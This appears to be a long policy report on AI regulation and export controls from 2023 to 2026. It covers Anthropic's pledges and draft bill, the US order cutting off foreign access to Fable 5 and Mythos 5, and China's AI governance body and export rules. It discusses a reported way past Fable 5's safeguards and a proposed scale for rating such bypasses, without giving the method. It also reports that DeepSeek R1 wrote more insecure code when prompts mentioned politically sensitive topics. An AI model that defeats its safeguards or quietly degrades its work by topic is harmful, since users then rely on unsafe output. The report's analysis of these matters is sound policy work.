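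Kaplan's argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it promised to pause. Observers should have trusted the company's commitments less after February than before, but not necessarily less than those of a company that never promised to pause.

### Whose sales a chip rule costs

Anthropic supports tight export controls on chips, which it does not sell. The controls reduce Nvidia's and AMD's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In May 2025 Nvidia mocked Anthropic's account of smugglers hiding chips in false pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, and said that American firms should innovate instead of telling tall tales.

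Nvidia argues that its sales serve the national interest. Besides lobbying to sell the H20 and H200, it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, which both needed chips, supported the bill, Microsoft publicly and Amazon privately. Congress left the measure out of its annual defence bill in December 2025.

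In March 2025, OpenAI described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-controlled and urged the US government to consider bans on models produced in China. A Chinese model might well be a security risk in a government office, but the bans would also have removed a cheap competitor without placing any burden on OpenAI.

Anthropic did give up revenue for part of its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, at a cost that an executive told the Financial Times would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The ban also helped Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers. Amodei took a bigger risk by attacking chip sales. He compared selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion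 in Anthropic.

### Binding tests, and a draft that weakened them

In June 2026 Amodei went beyond disclosure, arguing in an essay that the government should regulate the most powerful models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the proposal went beyond an executive order President Trump had just signed.

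Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) makes developers answerable to the government and requires them to use external evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists risk reports every six months, incident reports within 15 days, and penalties.

Anthropic would pay for these tests, as would every other developer above the threshold, and would lose sales whenever a test delayed a model. The rules would burden publishers of open weights more. The essay would have the government reverse a release that proved unsafe, which is impossible once people have copied the weights. It also requires developers to protect their weights from theft, without explaining how that would apply to a company that gives them away. Amodei also asks in the essay for tighter chip controls, which would reduce other American companies' sales.

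| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | Rivals it would burden |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models (OpenAI, 2023) | Developers above an unstated line, including OpenAI | Challengers near the line |
| Bans on Chinese models (OpenAI, 2025) | Users of those models | DeepSeek and other Chinese developers |
| Tight chip controls (Anthropic) | Nvidia and AMD | Chinese AI developers |
| Freer chip sales (Nvidia) | American AI developers, through stronger competition | Huawei |
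| Tests before release (Anthropic, June 2026) | Developers above a computing threshold, including Anthropic | Publishers of open weights |

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government could not block a model over automated research, the essay's fourth danger. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

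*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill two members of the House introduced in July. Both would override state laws on catastrophic risk, including SB 53. FRONTIER would require evaluators to meet standards and obtain a licence, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would weigh the harm a block would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim said the draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on company security and automated research.

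Anthropic had a reason to fear officials' discretion. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department made the company suspend foreign access to two models in June. Amodei had already asked in his essay for protection against political favouritism. But a court hearing would have provided that protection without relying on self-certified evaluators.

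Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft had translated the June framework for a few offices and did not include everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough". The company promised revisions, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

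The draft is closer to the kind of capture that Wei's experts feared than to the kind Sacks alleged. It would have burdened rivals very little, and OpenAI and Google would have benefited as much as Anthropic from a single national law and a high bar for any block.

### November 2026

On 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitted Sakana AI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary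 took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without changing anything. They also promised to be able to shut down models "within their control". Downloaded copies are outside a developer's control, so publishers of open weights such as Mistral could sign too. The text sets no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, called it too weak. Signing required little, so Google's and Meta's absence is weak evidence of how careful they are.

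Nine days later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a statement that concluded "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the danger, of using safety branding to win investors and staff, of quietly weakening its pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The statement appeared a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants AI development slowed, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go faster.

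The charge about pledges is accurate except for the word "quietly", because Anthropic announced the February change and defended it in the press. The October draft supports the charge about regulation, as does the company's effort to soften SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's own political arm had co-sponsored. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, runs another start-up.

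The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic because it alone trades on a reputation for safety. Farrell and Finnemore's argument about hypocrisy applies to companies as well as governments. OpenAI dropped its support for licences and Nvidia never claimed to be restraining itself, but neither had built its reputation on promising restraint.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) answered that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside each company, and limits on the speed at which AI may improve itself. Anthropic had already let in such evaluators voluntarily. A speed limit would hold back the leading developers most at first, because they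 have the most to gain from automating their research. It would also stop a company that had fallen behind from overtaking them the same way. On 1 December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

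## June 2026: Washington cuts off foreign access to two AI models

On 12 June 2026, while AI companies were lobbying Congress about future laws on model releases, the US Commerce Department used an existing law to stop a release. It told Anthropic that no foreigner could use the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without an export licence. The department withdrew the requirement eighteen days later.

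### From a voluntary review to a ban

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. PBS reported that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a new version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they may choose together with officials. Taking part is voluntary, and one clause states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence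 for releasing AI models. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the system existed. They share one underlying model. Fable 5, meant for the general public, has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

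At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, quoted in News Times, 2026). He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

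On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

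| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 American institutions |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of American organisations, with others to follow |

Mythos 5 remained under looser government control. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for it but was still consulting officials about which other partners, including foreign ones, should regain access.

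### How export law reached a running service

Exporters normally look up their product in published rules to find out whether they need a licence. But BIS can also tell a single company that certain exports need one, by sending what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The letter binds the company on receipt, and BIS does not have to publish it. BIS sent Nvidia such a letter in August 2022, six weeks before it issued the general rule on AI chips.

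The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

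Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting something. When a customer in Paris uses Fable 5, the model runs in a data centre and sends back an answer, and the customer never receives its weights or source code. BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. The Biden administration's 2025 control on model weights, class 4E091, did not cover remote use either. Now the department treated access itself as the export. Congress was meanwhile considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, a bill that would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

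The change could also affect chip rentals. BIS had long let Chinese companies rent time on American chips that they could not buy, but if access to a model is an export, access to a chip might be one too.

Mayer Brown points out two further weaknesses. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreigner. The firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the risk a factual basis. It also describes a narrower reading, under which BIS was claiming authority only over models with dangerous cyber abilities.

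Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick lifted the controls so quickly that the court may never decide the question.

Lutnick's order also fit poorly with the one Trump had signed ten days earlier, which included a clause against licensing. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, argued that the United States now had a licensing regime for advanced AI that it did not want to admit to. Strictly, Lutnick did not break the president's order, because the clause limits only that order's own section on model releases, and another clause preserves the powers departments already had by law. Still, a developer who read the clause as a general promise against licensing would have been wrong within two weeks.

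### What set it off

Everyone involved agrees that someone had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious it was and whether it was the real reason Washington cut off foreign access.

That evening Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complaining that officials had given it only verbal evidence and no specific details in writing. It considered the problem narrow. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that gave access to a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow problem justified withdrawing a model, no leading company could release one.

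Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says the report came from researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, produced the same results that had worried officials. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often.

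In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 had led to the controls. This fits a Politico report, cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If both accounts are right, the safeguards caused the dispute, and the company's refusal to withdraw the model led to the export controls.

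Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the fullest official explanation at a congressional hearing on 17 July (S&P Global, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because even strong safeguards may be too weak for a model with such dangerous abilities. The government has published no evaluation that would show whether these were.

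The press offered two more explanations. Semafor reported that Washington was worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This would help explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, since the Amazon report concerned Fable 5. Fortune (2026) suggested the order might have had more to do with Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", than with foreigners. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

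### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

The government's treatment of OpenAI, a rival company, is the best available check on the political explanation. On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had shown officials the model beforehand and shared the partners' names with them. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Altman wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

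Suppose a foreign official initially thought the June order was equally likely to be about security or a quarrel with Anthropic. Suppose also that the probability of Washington holding back OpenAI's model was 0.6 if it cared about security and 0.2 if it was punishing Anthropic. The news that it held back GPT-5.6 should then raise the official's belief in the security motive from 0.5 to 0.75. If Washington might also have restrained OpenAI to look even-handed while punishing Anthropic, the 0.2 might be 0.4, and the belief would rise only to 0.6.

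Washington treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, sending OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order three days after its own. But by then OpenAI had also seen what happened to a company that refused.

### An order that hurt an American seller

The capture charge is hard to apply to the June order. A government using security as cover to win foreign customers would be unlikely to cut them off from the most powerful widely available model. Anthropic lost access to its own market just after confidentially filing to go public, at a valuation of $965 billion. The cloud companies that resell its models also lost sales.

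Even so, the sacrifice is weaker evidence of the government's sincerity than its size suggests. Anthropic bore most of the cost, and an administration that was already feuding with the company may not have minded. It is also unclear why officials lifted the ban after 18 days. The new filter and the company's promises may have satisfied them, or they may have given in to pressure from industry, allies and Congress.

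The order did worse on openness. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what standards and evidence the department had used, whether it had tested every company's models against them, and what Anthropic had to do to regain access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler answered a month later that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not require one.

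At first, allies got no better terms than adversaries. The 2025 licensing plan had exempted 18 friendly countries, but the June letter exempted none, and the exemptions of 26 June went only to American institutions. A French engineer working for one of those institutions could use Mythos 5 again, while France's own cyber defenders had to wait. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access had set back allies' cyber capabilities.

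The best defence of the order on this point comes from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It argued that the episode was probably a genuine safety intervention "carried out through the wrong instrument". Export law restricts transfers to foreigners, so officials who wanted to stop a model quickly and had no other law to do it with would have had to aim at foreigners. Americans lost the models as well, which makes a plan to cut off Europe unlikely. This argument is persuasive about the first letter but less so about the second, because by 26 June officials had had two weeks to consider who could be trusted, and they chose only American institutions.

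### Europe's reaction

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote in response on 15 June that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk," according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). She had used almost the same words against the chip caps 17 months earlier. She called the dispute proof that Europe needed technological sovereignty, and urged the swift adoption of measures, which the Commission had proposed before the order, to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Asian technology. A Commission spokesman had already said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, Euronews (2026) reported.

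President Emmanuel Macron was hosting the G7 summit of rich democracies at Evian that week. On 17 June he said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced AI, but called their response "strictly nationalist", as Newsday (2026) reported. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes his efforts to have the most advanced models released abroad through "trusted partners". On 26 June Lutnick used the same phrase to refer to Americans.

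Macron thus accepted the rule's stated purpose but rejected its terms. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, was more critical. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal, a threat Europeans call the "kill switch". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians from across the political spectrum called for Europe to control its own AI, including Macron's ally Gabriel Attal and the nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders.

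### Rivals advertise a model nobody can switch off

The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. "Science should be global," its founder Tang Jie said, adding that high walls must never enclose the path to advanced AI (Invezz, 2026). He also called Anthropic's withdrawal of its models "deeply regrettable", DIGIT reported. Three days later Z.ai published the weights. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release.

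On 14 June the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. On 22 June the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced Fugu Ultra, promising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" in *Sakana Fugu*.

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three launches as responses to the order. The advertising probably was, but none of the products can have been built in a few days. A Sakana spokesperson called the timing "entirely coincidental", according to The Next Web (2026). Sakana's slogan promises more than Fugu can guarantee, because Fugu passes tasks to a pool of other models. Washington could cut off any American model in the pool, leaving customers dependent on the quality of the rest. Z.ai and Rio made a stronger offer, because customers can download their models' weights and nobody can recall them afterward.

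### Did the order undo American export promotion?

An executive order of July 2025, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), made it official policy to have American AI technologies, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide". Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the ban damaged this effort by showing foreign governments and companies that they could lose access to American AI overnight, and that lifting it did not restore their trust. They note that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, had advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

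Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many companies' models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures do not show how many customers the order drove away, because most of the rise must have come before June and OpenRouter's users can switch whenever another model is cheaper. Graylin and Rosenwasser also overstate the ban's effect when they say it locked most of the American labs' own engineers out of their flagship models. They base this on up to 70 percent of technical staff being foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers are American citizens, whom the order did not affect.

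Their case is stronger on future contracts. A bank or ministry that builds its software around a model will suffer if it loses access, even for 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised the law firm's clients to find every tool and automated process that might call on a restricted model, and to check whether foreign employees could access it. Buyers of American models did not have this burden in May, and it also falls on American customers with foreign staff.

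The Commerce Department said it had acted fast and kept the disruption short. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, said that in two weeks it had protected American security while keeping the country ahead in AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that if the guardrails on such a model failed, a hostile user could gain real advantages against financial and infrastructure systems. On 30 June, the day the controls ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If that comparison is even partly right, a few weeks of lost sales were worth accepting to check the safeguards. This argument supports a power to pause releases, but it does not explain why Washington could not tell its allies what it was checking.

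### The review system that applies now

Review of new models before release is still voluntary under Trump's June order, and Congress has not passed a law on the subject. The order is backed by the threat of another letter. When Representative Ami Bera asked at the July hearing whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that then offers its model for review may be acting from fear of punishment, which Hurd distinguishes from belief in a rule's legitimacy.

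Anthropic has also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of methods that defeat a model's safeguards. The scale would measure how much ability a method gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

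Leading sellers wrote this rule too. According to Anthropic's own test results, the weakness that led to the ban would score low on the first measure, so a government that had adopted the scale would have had little reason to act in June. That may be the right outcome, and companies and allies would at least know what to expect from a published scale. The scale would also suit developers who run their models as a service because, unlike publishers of open weights, they can respond to a bad score by adding a filter.

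Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control listing the technical abilities that concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to setting major policies through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on model releases, but added at the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

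## 2023–2026: China sells AI and proposes rules of its own

While the United States restricted exports of AI chips and, briefly, of AI models, Chinese companies published models that anyone could download, and the Chinese government asked other countries to join it in writing international rules for AI. China also restricts exports of drone parts and rare earths, and in October 2026 it proposed restrictions on AI models too.

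### From a list of principles to an organisation

On 18 October 2023, the day after BIS tightened its chip rules, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries that receive Chinese infrastructure loans. It calls on governments to respect one another's sovereignty, test AI systems according to their risk and keep them under human control. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", evidently a reference to the American controls.

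In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI skills and infrastructure. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), three days after President Trump ordered his officials to promote American AI exports. A Chinese diplomat, Ma Zhaoxu, said WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

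No country publicly joined WAICO for a year, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and most of the others were from Africa and Asia. The United States, India and the members of the European Union did not sign, according to Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained*. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to a notice republished by Fudan University (2026).

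China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2026), making China the first member to do so. Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that WAICO then had 38 founding members but was not yet fully operating.

The agreement commits WAICO to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software. None of this would stop a member from building or selling anything. The standards work could still help China commercially if members adopt standards that Chinese products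 already meet.

A government that signs gives up nothing and may gain training, technical help and goodwill in Beijing, so its signature is weak evidence that it trusts China's motives. The membership also has the same gap as the 2016 drone declaration. Apart from China, it includes almost none of the countries that sell leading AI models or make the chips.

Chinese state media present WAICO as the alternative to export controls. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in Economic Daily, praises China for building platforms while certain countries build "digital high walls". According to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute likewise contrasts a Chinese path of open-source models and wide membership with an American path of export controls and closed groups. A Fudan University report warns that poorer countries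 may otherwise remain customers, suppliers of data and "rule adopters". That could also happen inside WAICO unless it gives them a real say over its standards.

### How a free model earns money

A developer that publishes a model's weights earns nothing from the download. Users can run the model on their own or rented chips and adapt it without asking permission. The developer earns money by charging for access to the model on its own servers or, like Alibaba, by selling cloud computing. Popularity also attracts investors. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

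Much of the profit from published Chinese models goes to foreigners. Any cloud company can host a published model and charge for it, and Nvidia sells many of the chips that run it. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists Airbnb, Perplexity, DoorDash, the coding tool Cursor and the legal software firm Harvey among the American companies using Chinese models. Free models hurt American developers of closed models by forcing them to lower their prices, whereas the dominant firm that Salop and Scheffman described hurts its rivals by raising their costs.

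Users of open-weight models still depend on others for hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up more than 2,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so running the model requires at least 15 of them. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces the minimum to eight. Most small companies and many governments would have to rent that equipment, often from an American cloud provider.

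The user also depends on the developer for the next version, and inherits whatever the model learned in training. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the request mentioned subjects sensitive in Beijing, such as Tibet. That could be an accidental effect of training the model to follow Chinese censorship rules, but a bank using the code would have the same problem whether the flaws were accidental or deliberate. However, nobody in China can switch off a copy the bank has already downloaded.

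### Drone parts and rare earths

China has been much less generous with physical goods that other countries cannot easily make. Its Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government require export licences for dual-use items, meaning goods with military uses. The government can also put a foreign company on a control list, which bars anyone from exporting dual-use items to it, according to the lawyers Jiang and Xiong. China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* (2026) counts about 70 new items in this year's edition of the licence list.

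In September 2023 China began requiring licences to export certain drone engines, infrared cameras, radars and radio equipment, along with a temporary requirement for some complete consumer drones. The commerce ministry said the aim was to keep civilian drones out of wars. A year later China lifted the temporary control, added more parts to the list and prohibited the export of any civilian drone for military use.

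Russia and Ukraine both fight with Chinese-made drones and parts, so their war is a good test of whether China treats buyers equally. In May 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told reporters that China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine while Russia could still buy them, according to Bloomberg. Chinese officials replied that China strictly controls dual-use exports. Zelensky had an interest in making the accusation, and smuggling through other countries makes the claim hard to check.

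The measures against American drone makers had a clearer political purpose. China sanctioned Skydio in October 2024, after the company sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone. In June 2026 China added ten more American companies to its export control list, including Red Cat and its subsidiary Teal Drones, a supplier to the US Army. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

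Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and drones. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were 74 percent lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week. Some European car-parts makers stopped production lines, even though their governments had not joined the American tariffs.

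In October 2025 China claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths worth as little as 0.1 percent of the product's value. Chinese officials had long condemned Washington for using the same method to control chips made in Taiwan. China suspended its rule for a year after Trump and Xi met at the end of October.

| Foreign measure | Chinese measure | Link between them |
|---|---|---|
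| US widens its chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | One day later |
| US announces tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Two days later |
| US extends its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, 29 September 2025 | Rare-earth rule for foreign-made goods | Ten days later |
| EU adds 14 Chinese entities to its own list | 14 EU entities join China's control list, 24 July 2026 | China cites the EU's decision |

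CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control* describes the last of these exchanges. The sequence supports China's claim that it is responding to others. It also makes the official safety reasons hard to believe, because China tightened controls on magnets two days after a tariff and eased them when two presidents reached a truce, although the danger from magnets had not changed.

China's rare-earth restrictions are also older than the American chip controls. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged Chinese export quotas on rare earths at the World Trade Organization. China defended the quotas as conservation, but in 2014 the judges found that they served industrial policy. The United States had lost the 1996 petrol case on similar grounds, and in both cases the environmental problem was real.

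### A licence to export AI

China keeps a separate catalogue of technologies, covering know-how rather than goods, whose export it bans or restricts. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok, the government added recommendation algorithms to it, which gave Beijing a say in any deal. In July 2025 it added methods for extracting gallium and making battery materials, and removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the battery additions as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in those technologies.

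In July 2026 officials turned to AI models and discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese ones. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

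| Treatment in the draft | Examples in AI |
|---|---|
| Banned | Software that writes and mutates malicious code; large models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category; agents for defence |
| Licence required | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities; models trained on "important data"; tools that find software flaws |
| Almost automatic licence | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own data centres abroad |
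| No control | Access through apps, websites and programming interfaces; technology already public |

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer any listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control. The last condition fits the case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. In April China had ordered Meta to unwind its roughly $2 billion purchase of the company, Hogue-Spears recounts in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

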